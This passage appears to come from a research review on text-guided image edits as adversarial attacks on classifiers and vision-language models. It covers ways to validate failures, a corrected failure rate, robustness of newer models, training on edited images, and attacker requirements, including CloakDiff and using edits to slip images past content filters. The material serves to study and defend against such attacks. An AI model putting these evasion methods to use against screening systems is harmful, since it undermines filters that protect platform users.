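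The question would also need to change for text-guided edits, because a good response to "make it a vintage photo" should look modified. The researchers compare attacked images with the collection they came from rather than with an ideal photograph, and they note that this also works for stylised pictures. For a snow attack, the natural comparison would be with snow edits made without the attack's search. If people rated the two sets alike, the search would have added nothing they could see, regardless of how realistic they found the snow.

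### How well do automatic scores match people?

*SCOOTER* also compared its ratings with 15 distance measures that researchers use in place of people to score an image against its original. The most consistent measure, TOPIQ, rarely had a rank correlation above 0.3 with the ratings (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation), and for three of the six attacks the correlation was close to zero. Noise explains part of this, since images from some attacks had only about two ratings each. But the correlation was also near zero for AdvPP, which produced just 241 images, with about ten ratings each.

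Distances between whole sets of images seem to do even worse. One study measure was the Fréchet distance, a relative of FID, computed from the features of the network DINOv2. It ranked AdvPP last of the six attacks and NCF best, although people found NCF's images the most obviously altered. The researchers take this as a warning against such measures, but most of the reversal may simply come from the sample sizes. Fréchet distances tend to be larger for small sets of images, and NCF had about 2,700 images while AdvPP had 241. Leaving out cAdv, the attacks with more images had smaller distances.

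CLIP scores compare an image with words, which seems closer to a check of the label, but much depends on the words. For LANCE, Prabhu and colleagues used the same kind of directional score as Brooks and colleagues, based on the cosine of the angle between the change in the image and the change in the caption:

```
cos( E_I(x') − E_I(x) ,  E_T(c') − E_T(c) )
```

E_I and E_T are CLIP's image and text encoders, and c and c' are the captions before and after the edit. A value of 1 means the image and the caption changed in exactly the same direction.

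Suppose the editor adds the requested snow and also whitens the fox's fur. Suppose too that CLIP represents the snow exactly as the caption does, and represents the fur as a change at right angles to it and k times as large. The score is then

```
1 / √(1 + k²)
```

If the fur change is half as large as the snow change, the score is 0.89. If it is 4.9 times as large, the score is 0.2, which still meets the minimum that Brooks and colleagues set for InstructPix2Pix's training pairs. The minimum is probably so low because real changes in images and captions never match this neatly. But such a low minimum can let through large unrequested changes, including changes of species.

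LANCE tries to filter out edits that replace the labelled object by comparing the meanings of words with a language model called Sentence-BERT. This catches a caption edit that changes "dog" to "cat" in a photograph labelled "dog". Because the filter checks only words, it can't detect that the image editor has whitened a fox when the caption edit mentions only snow. It may also drop harmless edits, such as adding a dog bowl to a picture of a golden retriever.

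A vision-language model can answer a question about the finished picture. The *SCOOTER* researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instructions based on those for the human raters. It gave positive ratings, meaning the "real" side of the scale, to 95.8% of the real photographs. It gave negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the images from four of the attacks, but to only 61.4% of ACA's images and 29.5% of AdvPP's. Its average rating for AdvPP was +0.50, while people's was −0.52. GPT-4o cost $4.90 or less per attack, compared with about £215 for a human study, so it is a cheap way to catch crude alterations. It is least reliable on the most convincing images, which an attacker would most like to use, although newer models may do better.

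### Can one model certify an attack on another?

Suppose the attacked classifier labels an edited picture "timber wolf" and a second model labels it "red fox". Counting the picture as a valid failure assumes that the attacked classifier is wrong, which the check was supposed to establish. A check that rejects every picture both models label "timber wolf" also discards the pictures that fool both models, and these shared weaknesses are arguably the most important failures to find.

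Relying on the second model makes sense when it is much more accurate than the first and tends to make different mistakes. But image models are often trained on similar photographs, and many vision-language models use an image encoder trained much like CLIP. Models with such similar training are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

The problem gets worse if the search itself uses the second model. An attacker who keeps only images that model A misclassifies and model B accepts selects for B's mistakes as well as A's, so passing B's check is no longer independent evidence. For example, because Zhu and colleagues used a CLIP score in their genetic search, they needed volunteers, rather than CLIP, to confirm that the animals were still there.

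*SCOOTER* found that whether an attacked image fools other classifiers is only loosely related to whether people notice the edit. The researchers ran the attacked images through four more classifiers and counted how many each image fooled. People found NCF's recolouring the most obvious of all, yet 60.7% of its rated images fooled none of the four. The rank correlation between the number of classifiers fooled and the human rating was between −0.16 and 0.08 for all six attacks.

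The four classifiers were probably right about most of NCF's pictures, since an object in lurid colours usually keeps its label. A second classifier may therefore give some evidence about whether the label still holds, but none about whether the picture looks plausible. ACA is more worrying because it redraws the whole picture. The researchers describe the results as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with an abstract main object. Of ACA's rated images, 52.9% fooled all four of the other classifiers. Some of these probably no longer show the original object clearly, but we can't tell how many without labels from people.

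### Counting only the distant errors

Hu and colleagues tried to make the evaluation fairer by changing which answers count as errors. They point out that a label's boundary is often unclear and that a badly chosen boundary gives misleading results. They therefore set the boundary with a taxonomy, a tree that groups narrow labels under broader ones, and count an attack as successful only if the classifier's answer falls outside the correct label's broader group.

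ImageNet's classes come from a tree of categories that groups foxes with wolves and dogs as canines. Suppose a classifier labels one edited image of a red fox "Arctic fox" and another "timber wolf". If the label must match the exact class, both are errors. If any fox is accepted, only "timber wolf" is an error, and if any canine is accepted, neither is. The same set of images can therefore have three different attack success rates, so a study's rate doesn't mean much unless the study sets in advance which labels it accepts.

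Coarser labels help most with disputes over similar classes, where even people disagree. If added snow has whitened the fur a little, nobody needs to decide which species it is if the label is just "fox". But coarser labels also excuse real mistakes. A classifier can mistake a clear red fox for an Arctic fox and still be marked correct, and in some uses, such as identifying mushrooms, confusing similar species is the most dangerous kind of mistake.

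The rule also doesn't use the image itself, so it can't detect large changes of content. If an edit adds a teddy bear to a crib and the classifier answers "teddy", the rule still counts a serious error, because the two labels are far apart in any sensible tree. The same happens if the edit removes the fox and the classifier names whatever is left.

### Validity checks in software testing

Software engineers also generate images to make classifiers fail, and they have studied more directly whether those images are usable. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) start from the observation that classifiers, unlike ordinary programs, have no safeguard against invalid inputs. A square root function is supposed to reject a negative number, but an animal classifier will name an animal even when given a picture of a car.

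They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the classifier's list. This is a weaker condition than the one for a valid failure. If an edit turns a red fox into an Arctic fox, the image is still valid because people can label it, even though the label has changed. An unrecognisable blur is invalid. They also separate validity from realism, since an obviously doctored picture of a dog may still be easy to recognise as a dog.

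Riccio and Tonella tested five generators on three classification tasks, using 220 crowdsourced assessors and two automated validators. Two generators alter pixels, two alter the internal representation of a generative model, and the fifth converts a handwritten digit into a vector drawing and bends its lines. None uses text, but all change images with a known label on the assumption that the label still holds.

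Both validators rely on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. After training on the classifier's training images, it reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error marks an image as invalid. One validator, SelfOracle, sets the error limit from the training images alone, for instance so that it would reject 1% of them. The other, DAIV, also uses a set of clearly unrelated images, such as cars for a classifier of animals, and picks the limit that best separates the two sets. The choice of unrelated images can therefore change which test images DAIV counts as valid.

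The validators accepted 84% of the generated images, and their verdicts matched people's 78% of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good consensus, but it is too low for certifying individual failures. The study also found that the generators did not always preserve the original label, even in images that people could recognise. The validators had trouble with visually complex datasets, and with simple images that looked unlike the training data but were clear to people.

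That last weakness would matter a lot for text-guided attacks. An attacker asks for a fox in snow at dusk because such photographs are rare, but a validator of this kind flags unfamiliar images, so it would reject this valid test of the classifier. If the edit instead produced a flawless picture of an Arctic fox, the correct label would have changed, yet the validator would easily accept the picture if the training data contained many Arctic foxes.

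### Studies that asked about the label

A few studies of text-guided images asked people about the content, but their results are hard to compare. Prabhu and colleagues found the highest rates of labels that still fitted for ordinary pictures, 93% to 99%, but these were plain edits, with no search favouring images whose label had changed. Zhu and colleagues' volunteers rated how strongly the animal was present, not whether its label still fitted. Lin and colleagues' 43.5% is the attack's success rate across all runs, including those that never fooled the classifier, so it doesn't measure how many labels still fitted.

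Apart from Pal and colleagues' clinician, the judges also knew what the picture was supposed to show. People can easily agree that "red fox" is a plausible label for a pale fox in the snow, but some of them might choose "Arctic fox" if asked to pick from several kinds of fox. The 93% to 99% may therefore be too high for labels that are easily confused with others.

### A protocol, and a corrected failure rate

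A sound test starts from photographs that have one clear label and that the classifier labels correctly. *SCOOTER* used revised ImageNet labels to remove photographs that show none of the listed objects or more than one, which cut the 50,000 validation images to 39,394. One removed photograph shows a teddy bear in a cradle, and a classifier could correctly name either object. An edit can also introduce a second object, so researchers need to check for extra objects again after editing.

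*SCOOTER* then favoured photographs that the classifier labelled correctly with high confidence. This prevents easy attack successes on borderline images, but it also makes the starting set easier to classify than average. The classifier's failure rate on these photographs would probably be lower than on photographs in general.

For each photograph, the researchers should make a pass-through copy, a plain edit and an attacked edit. All three should come from the same editor, and the two edits should use the same text. Raters then see all of these mixed together, without seeing the originals or being told the classifier's answers. Raters can't choose sensibly among 1,000 labels, but they can choose from a short list containing the original label, its nearest neighbours, the classifier's answer, "something else", "more than one of these" and "can't tell". The labels should be in random order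 so that raters can't tell which one came from the classifier. For similar species or medical scans, the raters have to be experts. Raters should also judge, in a separate question, whether the picture is a believable result of the instruction.

The raters also need to be checked. Of the 599 people invited to the *SCOOTER* studies, 104 failed a short colour vision test, although all had reported normal colour vision. Many had simply not chosen "I don't see a digit" where that was the right answer, which suggests inattention more than colour blindness.

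Suppose a study makes 1,000 edits of correctly classified photographs, and the classifier gets 300 of them wrong. Raters reject 200 of the 1,000 because the original label no longer fits, and 180 of those are among the 300. The corrected rate is

```
(misclassified − rejected among them) / (all edits − all rejected)

  = (300 − 180) / (1,000 − 200)  =  120 / 800  =  15%
```

Without the correction, the failure rate would have been 30%. The correction subtracts 180 failures from the numerator because the classifier was not wrong to drop a label that no longer fit. It subtracts all 200 edits that lost their label from the denominator because they could not test whether the classifier would keep a correct label. This leaves 120 failures among 800 valid edits, or 15%. Dividing the 120 by all 1,000 edits instead gives 12%, which is how often an attempt produces a valid failure.

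People need to label only 400 of the 1,000 images: all 300 apparent failures, because errors there directly change the result, and a random sample of 100 from the other 700. In this example, 20 of the 700 have lost their label, so the sample should contain about three of them. If it contained one or six instead, the estimated failure rate would be 14.8% or 15.4%. With three raters per image, the check needs 1,200 judgements. A *SCOOTER* study collects 5,000 ratings for about £215, so cost is not a good reason to skip the check, at least for everyday objects.

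Suppose a model replaces the raters in the same example, and this checker accepts 90% of the edits that keep their label and 10% of those that don't. In the table's fourth row, the checker shares the classifier's weaknesses, so it accepts only half of the 120 valid failures. In the last row, the attacker has also searched for images that the checker accepts, so the checker accepts half of the 180 misclassified edits that have lost their label.

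| Who checks | Counted as failures | Edits accepted | Reported rate (%) | False failures among those counted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 300 | 1,000 | 30.0 | 60 |
| Reliable raters | 120 | 800 | 15.0 | 0 |
| Checker with independent errors | 126 | 740 | 17.0 | 14 |
| Checker that shares the classifier's weaknesses | 78 | 692 | 11.3 | 23 |
| Checker that the attack has also fooled | 198 | 812 | 24.4 | 45 |

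The checker's accuracy figures are invented, but the direction of the errors doesn't depend on them. A weakness shared by the checker and the classifier hides real failures and lowers the reported rate, while a search that uses the checker adds false failures and raises it. A study that uses a model to check its images therefore needs human labels for a sample of both accepted and rejected images, to find out whether its reported rate is too high or too low.

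## Do newer models fail on the same edits, and does training on them help?

In the few tests that include recent models, some handle changes described in words clearly better than older models do. But no published experiment appears to have tested how well a large self-supervised classifier such as DINOv3, or a leading vision-language model, recognizes objects in photographs edited with a current editor. Training on edited or generated pictures has raised accuracy on real images in several studies, but the labels have to be right. In one experiment, choosing at random which edits to keep lowered a classifier's accuracy to chance level.

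### Self-supervised classifiers

A self-supervised network learns from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. A developer then fine-tunes it on labelled photographs to make a classifier. Dünkel and colleagues tested several classifiers of this kind on their generated pictures, which gradually take on snow, fog or a new style. They compared each classifier's loss of accuracy with that of AlexNet, summed over the strengths s:

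```
relative loss = Σ_s [ E_f(s) − E_f(0) ]  /  Σ_s [ E_A(s) − E_A(0) ]
```

E_f(s) is the classifier's error rate at strength s, and E_A(s) is AlexNet's. A classifier with a relative loss of 0.5 loses half as much accuracy as AlexNet. The five classifiers below all use the ViT-B/16 architecture but differ in their pre-training.

| Pre-training | Relative loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Labels, standard ImageNet | 0.926 |
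| Labels, the larger ImageNet-21k | 0.722 |
| MAE (self-supervised) | 0.732 |
| MoCo v3 (self-supervised) | 0.669 |
| DINO (self-supervised) | 0.636 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervision helps more than additional labelled data. That holds for MoCo v3 and DINO but not for MAE, which did slightly worse than the network trained on ImageNet-21k. The baseline of 0.926 is also weak. DeiT3, a transformer of the same size trained on standard ImageNet labels with a more modern recipe, scored 0.610, better than all five. So a good training recipe seems to matter at least as much as self-supervision.

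The filter may have favoured DINO a little. Dünkel and colleagues removed pictures that no longer showed the right class, partly by comparing features from DINO's successor, DINOv2. The remaining pictures are probably easier for a related network to classify. The DINO in the table dates from 2021, so these results only hint at how DINOv3 would perform.

### CLIP, SigLIP 2 and models that answer questions

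*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP as a classifier on animal pictures made with Zhu and colleagues' genetic search over words. It replaced Midjourney with Z-Image, a newer open generator. The test set had 100 pictures of each of ten animals.

CLIP models averaged 38.25% accuracy on these pictures. SigLIP 2, a 2025 Google model that also matches images with text, did best overall. Jia and colleagues also looked at which parts of the picture influenced each model. For CLIP, these parts shifted away from the animal, while for SigLIP 2 there was no clear shift in the cases they examined.

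This is the best available evidence that a newer model resists failures created with text, but it has gaps. Jia and colleagues compare the results with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rather than on plain Z-Image pictures of the same ten animals, so the drop in accuracy combines the effects of the generator, the different task and the search. They also don't describe any human check that the animals were still in the pictures. But SigLIP 2 should also have struggled with any pictures that had lost their animal, so its advantage over CLIP is more informative than either model's accuracy.

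Two other datasets in the same study were made without the generator. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 real photographs that ResNet-50 models misclassified and that people label correctly about 90% of the time. RTA-100 contains photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as on a handwritten sticker. Resistance to pixel noise again did not carry over to visible changes. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP were less accurate than ordinary CLIP on both datasets, at 34.17% and 31.6%.

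Hu and colleagues give a reason to expect searches over words to work less well against models like these. Changing only the text keeps the attack within what the generator and the recogniser have both learned, and they suggest that a search relying on CLIP to preserve the meaning may be unable to fool CLIP itself. The 38.25% figure is some evidence against this, since the search used a CLIP score to keep the animal in the picture, but that score has little weight in Zhu and colleagues' version.

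To test models that answer questions, Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions and answers about the same animal pictures. PaliGemma 2 models, which use a SigLIP image encoder, stayed comparatively stable, while versions of BLIP-2 built on the language model OPT got much worse. The questions may concern the weather or the number of animals, so these scores don't measure how often a model misnames the animal. The answers also contain any mistakes GPT-4o made.

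### Edits that nobody is supposed to notice

CloakDiff, the most recent attack on vision-language models in this area, has a different aim, which is to let people share photographs without such models extracting personal details from them (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection*). Its changes to the photograph are meant to be imperceptible. It therefore tests whether a model reads a picture correctly when people see hardly any difference, whereas "Make it in snow" asks for a visible change and tests whether a model still recognises the fox.

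CloakDiff starts with a caption of the photograph and reconstructs the image with Stable Diffusion. During denoising, it pushes the image's CLIP features towards those of an unrelated target picture and manipulates attention much as DiffAttack does. A second network then hides the original photograph inside the altered one so the owner can recover it.

Lu and colleagues tested nine models, including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, both from 2025. They compared each model's captions for the original and altered photographs using BLEU-4, which measures the overlap in four-word sequences. On ImageNet photographs, the overlap was 27.1 out of 100 for Qwen2.5-VL and 23.9 for InternVL3.5. With an earlier diffusion-based attack, the overlap for Qwen2.5-VL was 47.7. Lu and colleagues' altered photographs had an average LPIPS distance of about 0.11 from the originals, well below the 0.29 for plain InstructPix2Pix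 edits.

A caption can have low overlap with the reference and still name the right object. "A dog lying on the grass" and "a brown puppy rests on a lawn" share no four-word sequence, but both could be correct. Lu and colleagues' test of personal details is easier to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL's score for inferring a person's occupation fell from 0.39 to 0.18, and its score for education fell from 0.52 to 0.36. These models therefore have weaknesses that a diffusion model can exploit, but we can't tell from this result how they handle snow, dusk or a new background.

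### Current editors, but other questions

Researchers use current editors to test vision-language models. AuditDM comes closest to an attack on naming, but its target was a small model that answered questions. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses FLUX.2 and Gemini Image to alter one visual concept at a time. In one example, the editor replaces seagulls with pigeons, which deliberately changes the label.

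The same paper checks each edit by using a detector and a segmentation model to outline the region that should change. An edit passes only if enough changes inside the outline and very little changes outside it. A test of classifiers could reverse this check, requiring a new background and an almost unchanged fox, but people would still need to confirm the species.

*VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) also ran a pass-through control, using a current editor, Google's Nano Banana, to reconstruct one image in each of about 1,000 pairs. Scores for question answering and captioning hardly changed. The editor's traces alone are therefore less likely to cause large errors in future tests, at least on similar tasks.

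Someone could repeat Liu and colleagues' plain edits on 500 photographs with a current editor and a current classifier for a few dollars, plus the cost of human labels. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports 4,396 successful edits out of 5,079 attempts with Qwen-Image-3.0 for about 643 yuan in total, or roughly two US cents per successful edit. Ma and colleagues also found that background replacement and colour changes are among the easier tasks for editors.

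### ALIA: edited photographs as training data

If a classifier fails on pictures of foxes in snow, the obvious fix is to train it on more such pictures. *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALIA (Automated Language-guided Image Augmentation), an early method for doing this with an image editor. A captioning model describes the training photographs, and a language model condenses the captions into a short list of settings, such as places or kinds of light. The editor then edits training photographs to show those settings, and each edited picture keeps its original label.

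Since some edits damage the object, ALIA filters the results in two steps. CLIP first removes pictures in which the edit has failed completely. A classifier trained on the original photographs then labels each remaining picture, and ALIA drops the picture if

```
confidence in the predicted label ŷ  ≥  t_ŷ
```

where t_ŷ is the classifier's average confidence on training photographs of class ŷ. If ŷ is the original label, the edit probably changed too little to teach the classifier anything. If ŷ is another label, ALIA assumes that the edit has turned the object into something else.

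Filtering on the second assumption guards against wrong labels, but it also removes the failures that an attacker looks for. If a classifier is confident that a clear red fox in snow is a timber wolf, ALIA treats the picture as damaged and removes it. ALIA can therefore add training images in settings where the classifier is unsure, but it can't correct the classifier's confident mistakes.

Dunlap and colleagues found that ALIA improved accuracy more than conventional augmentation, such as cropping and flipping, and more than images generated from text alone. They tested on real photographs, in tasks such as telling bird species apart and identifying animals at new camera locations. The gains can't come merely from learning to recognize traces left by the editor, because the test photographs contain none.

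### Counterexamples against shortcuts

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) keep the pictures that ALIA would discard. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. A classifier does something similar when it relies on a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer.

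In the main illustration, a classifier is trained to recognise blond hair. Few of the blond people in its training set are men, so it learns to treat a male face as evidence against "blond". A diffusion model, guided by the classifier rather than by text, edits a photo of a blond woman until the classifier's output changes to "not blond". Sometimes the edit darkens the hair and the new label is right, but sometimes it changes the face to a man's and leaves the hair blond, so the new label is wrong. A teacher, who may be a person or another program, compares the two pictures and decides whether the hair has changed. The program then adds the picture of the blond man to the training set with the label "blond", retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

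Bender and colleagues measured the average accuracy over four groups, such as blond men, blond women, other men and other women, so that a classifier can't score well while doing poorly on the rare group. In the first three tasks below, the misleading feature had a 0.96 correlation with the label, and the classifier had 1,000 training images. The middle column gives the result of adding diffusion-made variations without feedback.

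| Average group accuracy (%) | Original classifier | Undirected variations | Checked counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, misled by sex | 72.7 | 72.7 | 79.1 |
| Smiling, misled by a pasted copyright tag | 51.3 | 63.1 | 79.6 |
| Cancer in tissue, misled by the hospital | 55.3 | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| Type of ovarian follicle, misled by size | 65.9 | 65.9 | 83.9 |

Training on the checked counterexamples helped in every task. A rival method did better on the cancer task, with 81.3% accuracy, but it used labels identifying which images contained the misleading feature. Undirected variations helped only with the copyright tag, so adding more pictures is not enough on its own. The quality of the generator also matters. When Bender and colleagues substituted an older generator, DiME, accuracy on the cancer task fell to 48.4%, below the original classifier's.

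The weak point is the teacher, which in most of the experiments was a second classifier trained on data from which the researchers had removed the misleading correlation. Someone who already has such data could train the original classifier on it directly. Bender and colleagues also tested a human teacher, whose decisions improved the classifier too, but they ran that test only on synthetic pictures of grey squares.

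Large-scale pre-training reduced reliance on the shortcut but did not eliminate it. On the cancer task, a simple classifier on top of UNI, a large network pre-trained on tissue images, scored 70.6% without the counterexamples and 75.2% with them. The network trained from scratch improved from 55.3% to 78.7%, ending above the UNI classifier.

### Has the classifier learned about foxes or about the editor?

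An edited picture may carry faint traces of the editor's decoder. If a developer adds snow only to red foxes, the classifier can learn to associate those traces with the label "red fox". It may then do very well on new edits from the same editor without learning anything about snow, so gains on edited pictures need a separate check on real ones. It also helps to edit all classes at the same rate and to include pictures from each class that have been passed through the editor without an edit.

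Bender and colleagues measured the gains in their table on the tasks' own images, not on the generated counterexamples, although the copyright tags are artificial. For edited pictures they give only examples, not an error rate. The examples are encouraging. Before the repair, turning "not blond" into "blond" mostly meant changing the make-up, and afterwards it meant changing the hair.

Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on their generated pictures and gained more than 10% on ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, sculptures, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects. People made these renditions, so traces left by the editor can't explain this gain either. But eight of the benchmark's 14 changes were modelled on the styles in ImageNet-R, so the training closely matched the test. The result supports training on generated sketches to recognise real sketches, but it gives little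 evidence about whether training on generated snow helps with real snow.

These gains don't show that the retrained classifier would withstand a new attack. Instruct2Attack searches for edits that fool the classifier it targets, so it could find a different weakness in the retrained one. A fair test would rerun the whole search on the retrained classifier and have people label the edited images.

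### What wrong labels do to training

Suppose an edit has whitened a red fox, and the picture enters the training set with its old label. Let n be the number of training images of a given appearance with the correct label "Arctic fox", and m the number with the wrong label "red fox". If the classifier can't tell the two sets apart, it gives them all the same probability p of "Arctic fox", and training minimises

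```
−n · log p  −  m · log(1 − p)
```

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = n / (n + m). With 1,000 real photographs of Arctic foxes in daylight and 50 mislabelled edits that look the same, p is 95%, and the classifier still gives the right answer. With 20 real photographs at dusk and 50 such edits, p falls to 29%, and the classifier learns to label Arctic foxes as red foxes. Mislabelled edits do the most harm in conditions where real photographs are rare, which are the conditions people use an editor to fill in.

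Bender and colleagues saw an extreme version of this on the synthetic squares. When a random teacher decided which counterexamples to keep, one round of training reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. The generator was unchanged, so the labels caused the drop.

Filtering can leave a training set with very few wrong labels if few edits changed the class to begin with. Dünkel and colleagues' filter removed 88% of the pictures that had lost their class, along with 12% of the good ones. A filter based on CLIP's text scores removed 90% of the bad pictures but also 36% of the good ones, many of them hard cases that would have been useful for training. If 5% of 1,000 edits have lost their label, Dünkel and colleagues' filter leaves 6 bad pictures among 842, or 0.7%. If the developer trains only on edits that fooled the classifier, and 28% of those have lost their label, as in the earlier example,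 about 5% of the pictures left after filtering are still wrong. The actual share would probably be higher, because a search tends to find edits that are hard to judge.

Another approach is to check each edited picture by asking a vision-language model questions about it. *SafetyPairs* (2025) filters edits by FLUX.1 Kontext with about five yes-or-no questions per picture, covering what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. It rejects the edit if any answer is wrong. For a fox in snow, the questions might be whether there is snow on the ground and whether the fur is still red. Narrow questions are sensible because *EditInspector* (2025) found that leading models of the time were poor at assessing edits overall.

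The developer can also change the label deliberately. *Distill the Visual Evidence* uses an editor to change a picture so that a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question becomes true, then trains on the edited picture with that answer as the label. If the editor does nothing, the picture still shows the old answer and the new label is wrong, whereas the usual risk is that an edit makes the original label wrong.

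### What an attacker would need

*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* sorts attacks by what the attacker knows about the model, how many queries the attack takes and how accessible the target is. For image edits, it also matters whether the attacker may visibly alter the picture.

| Attack | What it needs from the target model | Change to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct2Attack | Its parameters | Visible, like an ordinary edit |
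| Zhu and colleagues' search over words | Its answers to many queries | A new picture |
| Wang and Cullina's decision-only attack | Whether each answer is still correct | Kept close to the original |
| Lu and colleagues' CloakDiff | Nothing, since CLIP stands in for it | Meant to be imperceptible |

Keeping the parameters secret therefore offers limited protection. CloakDiff takes about 19 seconds per image and never queries the target. Lu and colleagues report that common cleaning methods, including DiffPure, barely reduced its effect. The strongest closed models may be harder targets, since the survey notes a remaining gap for diffusion-based attacks on closed frontier models.

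A visible edit is useful only where the attacker controls the image file, as when uploading pictures to a website that screens them, but not when a car's camera takes the picture. A seller might edit a photo to put a banned item in an unusual setting, hoping that the filter will miss it and buyers will still recognise it. But the seller has easier options, such as photographing the item from an odd angle or sticking a misleading word on it, as in RTA-100. An edit that changes what the item looks like would also defeat the purpose.

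All the attacks in the table are researchers' experiments, so they don't show whether anyone has used a text-guided edit to get past a real filter. Such a case would be hard to detect, because the image could look like an ordinary photograph and the filter wouldn't flag it.
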